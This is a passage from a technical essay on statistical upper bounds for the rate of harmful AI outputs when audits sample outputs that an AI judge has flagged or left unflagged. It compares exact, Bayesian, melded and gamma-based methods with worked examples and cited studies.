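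$$\theta_{\max}\approx\frac{3.00}{s\,n_F/w_F+(1-s)\,n_U/w_U}.$$

In the running example, the 500 flagged reviews are as informative as a simple random sample of $n_F/w_F = 50{,}000$ outputs if the judge flags every harmful output, and the 1,500 unflagged reviews are as informative as a sample of $n_U/w_U \approx 1{,}515$ if it flags none of them.

The table gives the bound after a clean audit of 2,000 reviews, for four ways of dividing them. The percentages in the headings are the minimum sensitivities.

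| Flagged / unflagged reviews | No assumption | $r=1$ (1%) | $r=10$ (9%) | $r=100$ (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 1,980 | 0.150% | 0.150% | 0.150% | 0.147% |
| 500 / 1,500 | 0.198% | 0.150% | 0.050% | 0.012% |
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.296% | 0.150% | 0.030% | 0.006% |
| 1,500 / 500 | 0.591% | 0.150% | 0.021% | 0.004% |

With $r=1$, the bound equals the pooled one however the reviews are divided. With a larger $r$, moving reviews to flagged outputs lowers the bound, whereas without an assumption it raises the bound. The first few percentage points of assumed sensitivity lower the bound the most. In the running example, with 500 flagged and 1,500 unflagged reviews, assuming 9% sensitivity instead of assuming nothing divides the bound by about four. Going from 50% to 100% only halves it, to 0.006%.

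### Evidence for a minimum sensitivity

A clean audit provides no evidence about $r$, so that evidence must come from harmful outputs found another way. In theory, very few are enough. If the judge flags a single harmful output chosen at random, the 95% Clopper-Pearson lower bound on its sensitivity is 5%, which is more than $r=1$ requires. If it flags two out of two, the bound is 22%, enough for $r=10$, and if it flags five out of five, the bound is 55%, enough for $r=100$.

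Choosing these outputs at random is difficult because they must be drawn from all the harmful outputs the system produces, including those nobody has noticed. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, finding five by random sampling takes about 50,000 reviews, 25 times the audit's budget. Auditors will usually have to rely on substitutes that are easier to obtain, such as harmful outputs written for the purpose, user complaints or a related harm that is more common. All of these over-represent the kinds of harm that people already know about.

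A useful way to judge the assumption is to ask how much of the harm could be of a kind that the judge never detects:

- For $r=1$, such harm could make up as much as 99% of the total if the judge caught all the rest. Planted examples of the known kinds, most of them flagged, are reasonable evidence here.
- For $r=10$, the undetected kinds could still make up about 90%. The auditor should test each known kind of harm separately and use the worst result, since the mix in real traffic may differ from the mix in the test. The sensitivity on planted examples should be far above 9%, to leave room for unknown kinds.
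- For $r=100$, they could make up no more than half. Planted examples can't establish this, because they contain only the kinds of harm that their writers thought of. It would take harms found by random sampling, for example in earlier audits of the same system with the same judge.

Results from a different set of outputs are also hard to transfer. In the labelled sample of Lin and colleagues, flagged responses were 74 times as likely to be unsafe as unflagged ones, and the judge's sensitivity was 98% because it had flagged nearly half of the responses. An auditor with 1% of outputs flagged would have no basis in this sample for choosing between the ratio of 74, which implies a sensitivity of only 43%, and the sensitivity of 98%, which implies a ratio of about 6,000.

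When the minimum sensitivity is an estimate, the 5% allowed for error must cover both that estimate and the audit. The auditor can allow 2.5% for each, a form of error allocation that Li traces to a 1994 paper by Berger and Boos. Suppose that the judge flagged all six harms in a random sample of harms. The 97.5% lower bound on its sensitivity is then 54.1%. The 3.00 in the formula becomes 3.69, the logarithm of 40, and the bound after a clean audit is 0.013%. This is only slightly higher than the 0.012% for an assumed sensitivity of 50%, but it is valid only if the six harms really are a random sample.

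A wrong assumption is much worse. If an auditor assumes $r=100$ but the judge misses every harm, reviewers will confirm no harm in 84% of audits of a system with a true rate just above 0.012%, and the published bound will be too low in each of those audits.

Reliability engineers have faced the same choice. In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) combine failure-free tests of separate software components into a bound for the whole system. Their worst case puts all the failure probability on the least-tested set of components whose joint failure would bring the system down. They note that a further constraint on how often different components fail together could lower the bound but would be hard to justify without more research. A minimum sensitivity for an AI judge needs the same kind of justification, and $r=1$ is the only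 one of the three values I would accept without harms found by random sampling.

### When experts read every flagged output

If the flagged stratum is small, experts may be able to read all of it. They then know how many flagged outputs are harmful, and only the unflagged rate remains uncertain. To bound the overall harm rate, the auditor divides the known count by the total number of outputs and adds $w_U$ times the Clopper-Pearson bound for the unflagged sample.

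In the running example, experts would have to read another 9,500 flagged outputs to review the flagged stratum in full. If they found no harm in these either, the bound would remain at 0.198%, since the worst case already had no harm in the flagged stratum. Reviewing 9,500 more unflagged outputs instead would lower the bound to 0.027%. Full review is more useful when the flagged stratum does contain harms. If experts read all 10,000 flagged outputs and confirmed 60 harms, and the unflagged sample was clean, the bound would be 60 + 1,975 = 2,035 per million. Each flagged harm would raise the bound by exactly one output, with no margin for sampling error.

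In the audit of the Ash chatbot by Stamatis and colleagues, a random sample with no failures gives an upper bound of about 97 failures among the unflagged conversations. Adding the 3 failures that clinicians found among the flagged conversations raises the bound to about 100, the same as in the simpler calculation that ignored the flags. Reviewing the flagged conversations therefore did not lower the overall bound.

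### Small strata

When experts read a large part of a stratum, the binomial bound is too high, because they never read the same output twice. Suppose that a stratum has $N$ outputs, of which $D$ are harmful. If experts read $n$ different ones, the hypergeometric distribution gives the probability that they find no harm:

$$\Pr(\text{no harm found})=\binom{N-D}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

The bound for a single stratum is the largest $D$ for which this probability is above 5%. Scholz applies this bound to a stock of 200 rocket motors. If engineers test 12 of them and find no defect, as many as 42 of the 200 could be defective at 95% confidence. If they test 40, the limit is 12, while the binomial formula gives 14. The correction lowers the bound by roughly half of the fraction tested, so reading a tenth of a stratum lowers its bound by about 5%. In the running example, where experts read one unflagged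 output in 660, the correction lowers the bound from 1,975 to 1,973 per million.

For two strata, the bound is the largest total $D_F+D_U$ for which the product of the two probabilities is above 5%. The optimality proof still holds when whole numbers of harmful outputs replace rates. *On uncertainty of a proportion from a stratified random sample* (Hamada, Mitchell and Necker, 2015) presents a Clopper-Pearson-type bound for this setting, also based on the hypergeometric distribution.

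*Inference about binary populations from stratified samples*, a chapter with computer code, compares three valid methods on strata of 200 and 100 items, with samples of 50 and 25 that contain no cases. A method that Wendell and Schmee published in 1996 gives the lowest valid upper bound, 10 cases among the 300 items. Combining the evidence from the two strata by Fisher's method gives 16, and adding separate bounds gives 23. The bound of 10 consists of 6 cases in the larger stratum and 4 in the smaller. The cases are spread over both strata because each sample covers a quarter of its stratum, so a review has the same weight in either one.

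The finite-population bound applies only to outputs the system has already produced. An auditor who read all of them and found no harm would still have only a sample of the system's behaviour. The binomial bound is the right one for claims about future outputs, but only if the system and its users stay the same.

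## Exact bounds when reviewers confirm a few harms

When experts confirm some harms, an exact bound depends on which other results the auditor counts as equally good or better news. In the running example, the best exact method gives 0.199% when experts confirm three flagged harms (Outcome B) and 0.314% when they also confirm an unflagged one (Outcome C). These are the bounds from the methods in this section, with the pooled Clopper-Pearson bound for comparison:

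| Method | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate bounds, equal errors | 0.250% | 0.260% | 0.384% |
| Sum of separate bounds, uneven errors | 0.212% | 0.224% | 0.340% |
| Fisher's combination of p-values | 0.313% | 0.314% | 0.449% |
| Results ordered by estimated rate | 0.198% | 0.199% | 0.314% |
| Pooled Clopper-Pearson | 0.150% | 0.387% | 0.457% |

The pooled bound is valid only if flagged outputs are at least as harmful as unflagged ones. The other four bounds need no assumption about the judge. They must hold for every division of harm between the strata. Statisticians call this division a nuisance parameter because it affects the probability of each result but isn't the quantity of interest.

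### Adding a bound for each stratum

The simplest exact method, which Wright proposed in 1991, computes a Clopper-Pearson bound for each stratum, multiplies each bound by the stratum's weight and adds the products. If each bound is at least as high as the true rate in its stratum, the sum is at least as high as the overall rate.

Two 95% bounds on independent samples both hold in only 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of audits, so each bound needs a higher level. Šidák's correction uses $\sqrt{0.95}$, or 97.47%, which leaves an error of 2.53% for each stratum. In Outcome A, the flagged bound is then $1-0.0253^{1/500}=0.733\%$ and the unflagged bound is $1-0.0253^{1/1500}=0.245\%$. The weighted sum is

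$$0.01\times0.733\%+0.99\times0.245\%=0.250\%.$$

The Bonferroni correction, which gives each stratum an error of 2.5%, is valid even when the samples are dependent. *Tests and Confidence Sets when there are Nuisance Parameters*, a chapter of course notes, shows that Šidák's version is always slightly better when they are independent.

The chapter calls Wright's method "unnecessarily conservative" because it limits each stratum's total separately when only the overall total matters.

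An auditor can recover part of the loss by dividing the error unevenly. In a clean audit, a stratum with error $\alpha$ adds about $\ln(1/\alpha)$ times its weight divided by its number of reviews to the total bound. If the two errors must sum to 5%, the total bound is lowest when the errors are proportional to the strata's weights per review, which are in the ratio 1 to 33 in the running example. The flagged stratum then gets an error of 0.15% and the unflagged stratum gets 4.85%. The flagged bound rises to 1.30%, but this adds little because only 1% of outputs are flagged. The unflagged bound falls to 0.202%, and the total bound falls to 0.212%. Choosing the division after seeing the counts would invalidate the bound, but the auditor can fix it in advance because the weights are known before the reviews begin.

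### Combining two p-values

Another approach tests pairs of harm rates. For a given pair, each stratum has its own p-value, the probability of finding as few harms as the experts did, or fewer:

$$P_F=\Pr(X_F\le x_F\mid p_F),\qquad P_U=\Pr(X_U\le x_U\mid p_U).$$

Fisher's method combines the two p-values into $-2\ln(P_F P_U)$. For the true pair of rates, this statistic exceeds 9.49, the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom, in at most 5% of audits. A pair is therefore kept if $P_F P_U$ is at least 0.0087. The upper bound is the highest overall rate among the pairs that are kept.

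In Outcome A, the worst case again puts all the harm in the unflagged stratum. The flagged p-value is then 1, so the unflagged p-value can fall to 0.0087, which corresponds to 4.74 expected harms in the unflagged sample. Each expected harm adds 0.00066 to the bound, for a total of 0.313%. The lowest valid bound corresponds to only 3.00 expected harms.

Fisher's threshold is too conservative here because it allows for two p-values that can both be small by chance. If no flagged output is harmful, the flagged p-value is always 1 and only the unflagged one varies. At the harm rate of 0.313%, the probability of a clean audit is 0.87%, far below the permitted 5%. *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples* tests the method on a simulated population of 10,000 items, including 700 cases, divided into three strata. The 95% bound was at or above the true value in 999 of 1,000 samples.

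Fisher's combination is useful when there are many strata, for example if an auditor divides outputs into ten bands by the judge's score. By the same chapter's count, 300 cases can be distributed among ten strata of 400 items each in about $6\times10^{16}$ ways, too many for a computer to check. With Fisher's combination, a computer can find the worst-case allocation by adding one case at a time to whichever stratum lowers the product of the p-values least. This works because each case added to a stratum lowers that stratum's p-value by a larger factor than the previous case did.

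### Ordering the possible results

The lowest bounds in the table come from a construction that Wang (2021), in *A Unified Approach for Constructing Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests Using h-function*, traces to a 1957 paper by Buehler. Wendell and Schmee applied it to stratified samples in 1996. It has four steps:

1. Before the audit, rank all possible results by their estimated harm rate $\hat\theta$.
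2. After the audit, list the results that rank no higher than the observed one. For Outcome B these are zero, one, two or three flagged harms, with no unflagged harm.
3. For a candidate rate $\theta$, try every division of harm between the strata and calculate the total probability of the listed results. Keep the largest.
4. Report the highest $\theta$ for which this largest probability is at least 5%.

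In symbols, with $\hat\theta_{\text{obs}}$ for the observed estimate, the bound is

$$B=\max\Big\{\theta:\max_{w_Fp_F+w_Up_U=\theta}\Pr\big(\hat\theta\le\hat\theta_{\text{obs}}\mid p_F,p_U\big)\ge0.05\Big\}.$$

The bound is exact, meaning that the probability of it falling below the true rate is less than 5%. A result can give a bound below the true rate only if that result and all lower-ranked ones have a combined probability below 5% at the true pair of rates. This applies to the highest-ranked result whose bound is too low, and no other such result ranks above it, so all of them together have a probability below 5%.

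For Outcome B, the probability in step 3 is $\Pr(X_F\le3\mid p_F)\,(1-p_U)^{1500}$. The table gives it for two candidate rates and four divisions of harm:

| Harmful outputs that are flagged, per million outputs | Overall rate of 1,980 per million | Overall rate of 2,000 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.96% | 4.82% |
| 14 | 5.04% | 4.89% |
| 60 | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 0.07% | 0.06% |

A rate of 1,980 per million cannot be ruled out, because one division, with 14 flagged harmful outputs, gives a probability above 5%. At 2,000 per million, no division gives a probability that high. A finer search puts the bound at 1,985 per million, or 0.199%. An auditor who tried only the division with no flagged harm would get a bound of 1,975 per million, which is slightly too low.

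The search is quick with two strata. Fixing $\theta$ and $p_F$ determines $p_U$, so a computer has to vary only $p_F$. The largest probability never rises as $\theta$ rises, because lowering either harm rate makes the listed results more likely. The program can therefore find the bound by repeatedly halving an interval of candidate values of $\theta$. For Outcome C, it adds the probabilities of only 41 results: those with up to 36 flagged harms and no unflagged harms, and those with up to three flagged harms and one unflagged harm.

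Thirty-six flagged harms and no unflagged ones give exactly the same estimate as Outcome C, because one unflagged harm counts as much as 33 flagged ones. Rounding errors in a program can break such ties. Scoring each flagged harm as 1 and each unflagged harm as 33 avoids this.

*Inference about binary populations from stratified samples* compares the methods on two strata of 5,000 items each. A sample of 100 from one stratum contains two cases, and a sample of 50 from the other contains one. The estimated total is 200 cases, and the 95% upper bound is 599 by Wendell and Schmee's method, 701 by Fisher's and 876 by Wright's. *Exact Confidence Intervals for Sums of Independent Binomial Proportions* also compares three exact approaches and prefers the one that takes the largest p-value over all values of the nuisance parameters, as step 3 does.

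### Why one unflagged harm matters more than three flagged ones

The three flagged harms in Outcome B raise the bound by only 10 per million from its value in Outcome A. The increase is small because each expected harm in the flagged sample adds only 20 per million to the overall rate. In the worst case for Outcome B, 14 of every million outputs are flagged and harmful, and 1,971 are unflagged and harmful. Even 30 flagged harms would raise the bound only to about 2,400 per million.

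Finding one unflagged harm instead of none raises the worst-case expected number of unflagged harms in the sample from about 3.00 to about 4.74. Each expected harm adds 660 per million to the bound, so the bound rises by about 1,150 per million between Outcomes B and C.

The exact bound in Outcome B is 33 times the estimate of 60 per million. If the judge flags every harmful output, the bound describes the system poorly. But without an assumption about the judge, an exact bound can't go below 1,975 per million, the minimum after a clean audit, unless it falls when experts find more harm.

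### How an assumption about the judge changes the bound

The same search can include the assumption that flagged outputs are at least $r$ times as harmful as unflagged ones. The auditor simply leaves out the divisions of harm that violate it. The bounds become:

| Assumption | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.198% | 0.199% |
| $r=1$ | 0.150% | 0.198% |
| $r=10$ | 0.050% | 0.113% |
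| $r=100$ | 0.012% | 0.029% |

Assuming $r=1$ lowers the bound after a clean audit but barely changes it in Outcome B. If both strata had a harm rate of 0.198%, experts would expect to find about one harm in the 500 flagged reviews, so finding up to three would be little evidence against that rate. The pooled bound, which needs the same assumption, is almost twice as high.

Flagged harms matter more under stronger assumptions. With $r=100$, the three harms more than double the bound, from 0.012% to 0.029%.

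### Choosing the order

The ranking of results affects the bound because every result ranked below the observed one adds to the probability in step 3. Suppose an auditor ranks results by unflagged harms first, because they consider any unflagged harm worse than any number of flagged ones. Outcome C then ranks above a result in which all 500 flagged reviews are harmful and no unflagged reviews are. Every flagged output can now be harmful in the worst case, which raises the bound for Outcome C from 0.314% to 1.2%.

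Ordering by the estimate works well when experts confirm few harms, but it can give a loose bound when the judge is very precise. Suppose experts confirm 440 of the 500 flagged outputs as harmful and none of the unflagged ones, which gives an estimate of 0.88%. Thirteen unflagged harms and no flagged ones would give a slightly lower estimate, 0.86%, so the auditor has to count that result as no worse than the observed one. The bound is about 1.37%. Wright's method with equal errors gives about 1.15%, because it uses the flagged count to limit the harms in the flagged stratum directly.

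*Inference about binary populations from stratified samples* found a similar reversal with two strata of 100 items and a sample of 30 from each. With 20 cases in one sample and none in the other, Fisher's method gave a bound of 83, Wendell and Schmee's gave 85 and Wright's gave 89. The chapter concludes that Fisher's method tends to be better when rates differ greatly between strata.

When the observed counts are small, Wendell and Schmee's p-value equals the product of the two stratum p-values. In Outcomes A and B, this is because the results that rank no higher than the observed one are exactly those with no more flagged harms and no more unflagged harms. Since the samples are independent, the probability of that set is $P_F P_U$. The test therefore compares the product with 0.05, whereas Fisher's method compares it with 0.0087.

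Li, Spertus and Stark (2025), in *Exact and Conservative Inference for the Average Treatment Effect in Stratified Experiments*, show that the choice between valid methods can change a conclusion. They reanalysed a trial of the drug vedolizumab in 102 patients, divided into two strata by antibiotic use. An interval built from Wendell and Schmee's bounds put the increase in the remission rate between 4 and 39 percentage points. A faster method, which Stark designed for many strata, gave an interval from −1 to 41 and so did not rule out zero effect.

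In their simulations, Wendell and Schmee's method generally gave narrower intervals than Stark's, but it took minutes with three small strata and did not finish within half an hour with four or five. Computing time is no reason to avoid it in an audit with only two strata, flagged and unflagged.

### Turning an approximate bound into an exact one

Many approximate bounds are easy to calculate but fail too often. Wang's h-function method converts any of them into an exact one. For an upper bound, let $U(x)$ be the approximate bound for a result $x$, and define

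$$h(x,\theta_0)=\max_{\theta\ge\theta_0}\Pr\big(U(X)\le U(x)\big),$$

where the maximum also covers every division of harm. The repaired bound is the highest $\theta_0$ for which $h$ is at least 5%. The function $h$ is a p-value that depends on both the observed result and the candidate rate.

For one-sided bounds, this is Buehler's construction, with the approximate bound used only to order the results. Two approximate bounds that rank the results the same way therefore lead to the same exact bound, even if one is ten times as high as the other. Wang notes that this exact bound is the smallest with that order.

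The pooled Clopper-Pearson bound, for example, ranks results by the total number of harms. Correcting it so that it holds without an assumption about the judge raises the bound to 0.511% in Outcome B and 0.603% in Outcome C. Because this ranking treats three unflagged harms the same as three flagged ones, the worst case for Outcome B has 7.75 expected harms in the unflagged sample.

Wright's sum is a better starting point because it is already exact, and the method can only lower an exact bound. With equal errors, Wright's bounds of 0.250%, 0.260% and 0.384% fall to 0.198%, 0.199% and 0.314%, the same bounds as when the results are ordered by the estimate. For the audit with 440 flagged harms, the bound falls from about 1.15% to about 1.05%, while ordering by the estimate gives 1.37%. I would use Wright's sum to order the results if the judge might be very precise. An auditor has to choose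 the order before the reviews, because picking the lowest of several exact bounds afterwards would not give an exact bound.

For two-sided intervals, Wang measures how far a candidate rate lies inside the starting interval, using the distance to the nearer end:

$$T(x,\theta_0)=\min\{\theta_0-L(x),\;U(x)-\theta_0\}.$$

A candidate's p-value is the largest probability, over all divisions of harm, that $T$ is at most its observed value. The new interval contains the candidates with p-values above 5%. Repeating the method from this interval either shrinks it or leaves it unchanged.

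The starting interval can be a single number. For 16 trials, Wang starts from the observed proportion, an interval of zero length whose coverage can be zero. Applying the method once gives an exact 95% interval, which runs from 0 to 21.88% when there are no successes. Starting from the Wald interval, which uses the normal approximation, gives 0 to 17.09%. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound with no successes is 17.08%.

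Both intervals are exact, so guaranteed coverage does not show that the starting point was good. In another of Wang's examples, which estimates the mean of a normal distribution, starting from the sample mean gives the standard interval, but using three times the sample mean instead gives an interval that contains every number.

Lu, Wang and Xie apply the two-sided method to weighted sums of proportions in *Exact interval estimation for the linear combination of binomial proportions* (2024). One example is a study of the fungicide Avadex, in which 4 of 18 male mice and 1 of 15 female mice developed tumours. They calculate an interval for each of the 304 possible results and repeat the process until the intervals stop shrinking, which took fewer than 20 rounds in all their examples. For two proportions, they recommend starting from an approximate interval, either the adjusted score interval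 or the fiducial interval. Several of the approximate intervals they tested had coverage far below 95% at some rates.

The full two-sided procedure would take a lot of computation in the running example, which has 752,001 possible results. A one-sided bound takes much less, because the auditor has to run the search only for the observed result.

Lu, Wang and Xie warn that standard software may find a local maximum instead of the global one, which would make the interval too short. As a check, they calculate the coverage at 140,000 pairs of rates, including all pairs on a grid with steps of 0.5 percentage points. That spacing is too wide for rare harms. In Outcome B, the bound (0.199%) and the worst flagged rate (0.14%) both lie between the grid's first two points. An auditor should use steps of about 0.01 percentage points or less for the flagged rate, and finer ones for the unflagged rate.

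### Averaging over the division of harm

Jaworski and Zieliński (2019), in *The Shortest Confidence Interval for the Weighted Sum of Two Binomial Proportions*, avoid searching for the worst case. For each overall rate, they average the probability of a low estimate over all possible divisions of harm between the strata. They cite Zieliński's 2018 work as showing that the resulting interval has at least the stated coverage. For some divisions the coverage is lower, and in the running example the error is large.

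Their average gives equal weight to every possible value of $p_F$. When $\theta$ is below 1%, $p_F$ can be anything from 0 to $\theta/w_F$, so this is the same as treating every judge sensitivity $s$ from 0 to 100% as equally likely. For Outcome A, the bound solves

$$\int_0^1 e^{-50{,}000\,\theta s}\;e^{-1{,}515\,\theta(1-s)}\,ds=0.05,$$

where 50,000 is $n_F/w_F$ and 1,515 is $n_U/w_U$. The solution is 0.027%, about a seventh of the lowest valid bound.

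At that rate, the probability of a clean audit is about one in a million if the judge flags every harmful output and 66% if it flags none. The average over all sensitivities is 5%, but each audit uses a judge with only one sensitivity. If the judge flags none of the harmful outputs and the true rate is just above 0.027%, the bound is too low in 66% of audits, so its coverage is about 34%.

This calculation uses Jaworski and Zieliński's definition of the interval. They prove that their shortest 95% interval is one-sided when the estimate is no larger than the greater of the two weights per review. In Outcomes A and B, the interval therefore starts at zero, and the whole 5% error is at the upper limit. For Outcome B, that limit is 0.065%, about a third of the exact bound.

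Jaworski and Zieliński noticed that the shortest interval's coverage falls below the stated 95% at some overall rates in their example, which has samples of 20 and 30 and weights of 0.3 and 0.7. They say this contradicts the definition of a confidence interval. Their example is a mild test because its two weights per review, 0.015 and 0.023, are close. How harm is divided between the two groups therefore matters much less than in the running example, where one weight per review is 33 times the other.

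They draw a random number that moves each limit part of the way towards its value for the next possible result. They plot coverage against the overall rate and find that it is always at least 95%. But a plot with one value for each overall rate can't show how coverage varies with the division of harm between flagged and unflagged outputs. In Outcome A, the random draw would put the upper limit between 0.027% and 0.043%. If every harm is unflagged and the true rate is just above 0.043%, 52% of audits are clean, and the limit is too low in all of them whatever number the auditor draws.

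## Bayesian and melded bounds

An exact bound requires a search for the worst division of harm between the strata. Bayesian and melded bounds replace that search with a one-line simulation. The auditor gives each stratum's harm rate a probability distribution, draws many pairs of rates, and reports a high percentile of the resulting overall rates. In the running example, melding gives bounds slightly above the exact ones. Jeffreys priors give a bound of 0.128% after a clean audit, about a third below the lowest valid bound.

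### One simulation for three kinds of bound

The simulation has three steps:

1. Draw $p_F$ from one Beta distribution and $p_U$ from another, independently.
2. Compute $\theta=w_F\,p_F+w_U\,p_U$.
3. Repeat this a million times and report the 95th percentile of the results.

In R, the melded bound for the running example is `quantile(0.01*rbeta(1e6, xF+1, 500-xF) + 0.99*rbeta(1e6, xU+1, 1500-xU), 0.95)`. With a million draws, the random error in Outcome A is about 3 harmful outputs per million. Changing the Beta parameters changes what kind of bound comes out:

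| Method | Beta parameters | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melding | $x+1,\;n-x$ | 0.200% | 0.206% | 0.321% |
| Uniform priors | $x+1,\;n-x+1$ | 0.199% | 0.205% | 0.321% |
| Jeffreys priors | $x+\tfrac12,\;n-x+\tfrac12$ | 0.128% | 0.134% | 0.265% |
| Exact, ordered by estimated rate | (none) | 0.198% | 0.199% | 0.314% |

With uniform or Jeffreys priors, the Beta distributions are posteriors that describe how plausible each harm rate is after the audit. The 95th percentile is then a credible bound, meaning that $\theta$ lies below it with 95% probability, given the prior.

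The melding distribution Beta($x+1$, $n-x$) is an upper confidence distribution, not a posterior. Each of its percentiles is the Clopper-Pearson upper bound at that confidence level, so the 80th percentile is the 80% bound. Fay, Proschan and Brittain (2014) introduced melding in *Combining One-Sample Confidence Procedures for Inference in the Two-Sample Case* to combine two such one-sample procedures, for example into an interval for the difference or ratio of two proportions.

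Each sample also has a lower confidence distribution, Beta($x$, $n-x+1$), whose percentiles are lower bounds. In the documentation of an R function for melding, Fay notes that valid intervals for discrete data require both the lower and upper distributions. An upper bound on a difference uses the upper distribution for one proportion and the lower distribution for the other. A weighted harm rate rises with both $p_F$ and $p_U$, so its upper bound uses the upper distribution for each. Melded intervals have kept their coverage in simulations, which is weaker evidence than the proof behind the exact methods.

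Melding and uniform priors give almost the same answer because their parameters differ only by one in $n$. The uniform prior gives a slightly lower bound than Clopper-Pearson for a single sample. With two strata, its bound in Outcome A is above the lowest valid bound because the flagged stratum adds some harm to the estimated total even when experts found none there.

If experts confirm no unflagged harm, the melded bound has a simple approximate formula. Write $c_F=w_F/n_F$ and $c_U=w_U/n_U$ for the weights per review. Then

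$$B\approx c_U\left[\ln 20+(x_F+1)\ln\frac{c_U}{c_U-c_F}\right].$$

In the running example, the second logarithm is $\ln(33/32)=0.031$. Each flagged harm therefore raises the bound by about 20 per million, which is close to its weight per review. The three flagged harms in Outcome B raise the melded bound by 61 per million and the exact bound by only 10.

*bootComb* (Henrion, 2021) applies the same simulation to any formula that combines independent estimates. It fits a distribution to each published confidence interval, draws from each distribution, combines the draws using the formula, and takes percentiles of the results. One example multiplies the share of people infected with hepatitis B (3.5%) by the share of infected people who have antibodies to hepatitis D (4.5%). The result is 0.16%, with an interval from 0.11% to 0.25%. In 1,000 simulated studies, intervals computed this way contained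 the true value 95.1% of the time.

That example is easier than an audit of rare harms because its fitted distributions correspond to samples with about 40 and 70 positive results. At such counts, it hardly matters whether the first Beta parameter is $x$, $x+\tfrac12$ or $x+1$, but when experts find no harm, the upper bound depends heavily on that choice.

### Where melding is wasteful

Melding adds one imaginary harm to each stratum, since the first parameter is $x+1$ in both. In the running example, this raises the bound only slightly because a flagged harm has only a thirty-third of the weight of an unflagged one. The effect grows as the weights per review become more equal.

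Suppose a judge flags half of all outputs and experts review 1,000 from each half. Each review then has a weight of 0.0005. If the experts find no harms, the exact bound is 3.00 × 0.0005 = 0.150%. The melded bound is the 95th percentile of the sum of two exponential variables, which is 4.74 × 0.0005 = 0.237%, or 58% higher. If an auditor instead divided the outputs into ten equal bands by the judge's score and reviewed the same large number in each, the melded method would add ten imaginary harms. The melded bound would then be 15.7 times the common weight per review, more than five times the exact bound.

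Requiring a safety margin in each stratum separately makes the combined bound looser than necessary. Wright's sum of separate bounds has this problem. Melding has it to a lesser degree, because two independent draws are rarely both near their upper limits. If the weight per review is equal across strata, the audit finds no harm, and each stratum is allowed an error of about 2.5%, Wright's bound would be about 7.4 times the weight per review.

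### The gamma method

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they compare death rates between populations with different age distributions. They weight the rate in each age group by that group's share of a standard population, which gives a weighted sum of counts. They usually assume each count is Poisson, so the same methods suit an audit of rare harms.

Fay and Feuer (1997), in *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates*, add one imaginary event to the whole study and place it in the group with the largest weight. They then match a gamma distribution to the resulting mean and variance and take its upper percentile. For an audit, let $c_M$ be the larger weight per review and let $v=c_F^2x_F+c_U^2x_U$ be the estimated variance. The bound is the 95th percentile of a gamma distribution with

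$$\text{mean}=\hat\theta+c_M,\qquad \text{variance}=v+c_M^2 .$$

For Outcome B, the estimate is 60 harmful outputs per million and $v$ is $3\times20^2=1{,}200$. Adding the imaginary unflagged harm gives a mean of 720 and a variance of 436,800. The shape parameter is the squared mean divided by the variance, or 1.19, and the scale is the variance divided by the mean, or 607. The 95th percentile is 2,031 per million, or 0.203%.

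When an audit finds no harms, $\hat\theta$ and $v$ are both zero, and the gamma distribution becomes an exponential distribution with mean $c_M$. Its 95th percentile is $3.00\times c_M$, the same as the approximate formula for the lowest valid bound. This holds regardless of the number of strata or how similar their weights are, so the gamma method avoids the unnecessarily high bound that melding can give at zero harms.

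Fay and Feuer chose the largest weight to try to keep the bound conservative, because the data do not show where the next event would occur. In their example of Down's syndrome in Michigan, the age-adjusted rate among children who were at least fifth in birth order was 75.5 per 100,000 births, based on 740 cases. None of these cases came from the 327 births to mothers under 20, but that age group's weight was so large that a single case in it would have raised the rate to 110.2.

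The gamma interval for this rate has an upper limit of 188.3, compared with 84.6 and 83.9 for two earlier approximate methods. Fay and Feuer simulated such data with a rate of 42.5 per 100,000 among the youngest mothers. The earlier methods' upper limits were too low in 16% and 20% of samples, against an intended 2.5%, while the gamma limit was never too low. Unflagged outputs resemble the youngest mothers in this example because a sample with no harm can account for most of the uncertainty.

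In 500 simulated settings with 18 groups and an average of ten events, the gamma intervals were about 10% longer than those of the earlier methods. Fay and Feuer also tried replacing the largest weight with the average weight of the observed events, but coverage then fell too low when the weights varied widely.

Later authors looked for shorter intervals. Tiwari, Clegg and Zou, in *Efficient interval estimation for age-adjusted cancer rates*, proposed a modification that spreads the imaginary event evenly over all the groups. Fay and Kim published a mid-P version in 2017. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, describe it as a coin toss between two gamma distributions, one with the imaginary event and one without. The three versions give these bounds in the running example:

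| Gamma method | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay and Feuer | 0.198% | 0.203% | 0.318% |
| Fay and Kim (mid-P) | 0.152% | 0.159% | 0.277% |
| Tiwari and colleagues | 0.128% | 0.134% | 0.264% |

The last row nearly matches the row for Jeffreys priors above. With two strata, spreading one imaginary harm evenly adds half a harm to each, as the Jeffreys prior does when harms are rare, so the two methods have the same mean and variance. If the judge misses every harm and the true rate is just above 0.128%, 14% of audits find no harms, and both bounds are too low in all of those audits.

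After a clean audit, the mid-P bound is $2.30\times c_M$. If the judge misses every harmful output, the bound's coverage dips to 90%, as it does for mid-P on a single sample.

Talih and colleagues compared the methods on simulated deaths in 3,147 United States counties, by race and cause. One group contained 443 counties with 10 to 19 deaths among Hispanic residents and widely varying weights. The Fay-Feuer and mid-P intervals reached 95% coverage in all 443 counties, and the intervals of Tiwari and colleagues reached it in 358. In some other groups, particularly where the weights varied less, the mid-P intervals fell short of 95% coverage.

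These results provide little evidence about mid-P in an audit of rare harms. Talih and colleagues concentrated on counties with at least ten deaths, because health agencies suppress smaller counts, and they measured two-sided coverage. The dip to 90% occurs when the experts find no harms. Talih and colleagues also point out that nobody has proved the original Fay-Feuer interval is conservative, although every simulation so far suggests it is. An auditor who finds no harms doesn't need to rely on that conjecture, because the bound then equals one that has been proved conservative.

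### Why the prior on the unflagged stratum decides the answer

The gap between 0.128% and 0.199% in Outcome A comes almost entirely from the prior on the unflagged rate. Replacing the Jeffreys prior with a uniform prior raises the bound by about 710 per million when only the unflagged rate's prior is changed, and by about 10 per million when only the flagged rate's is.

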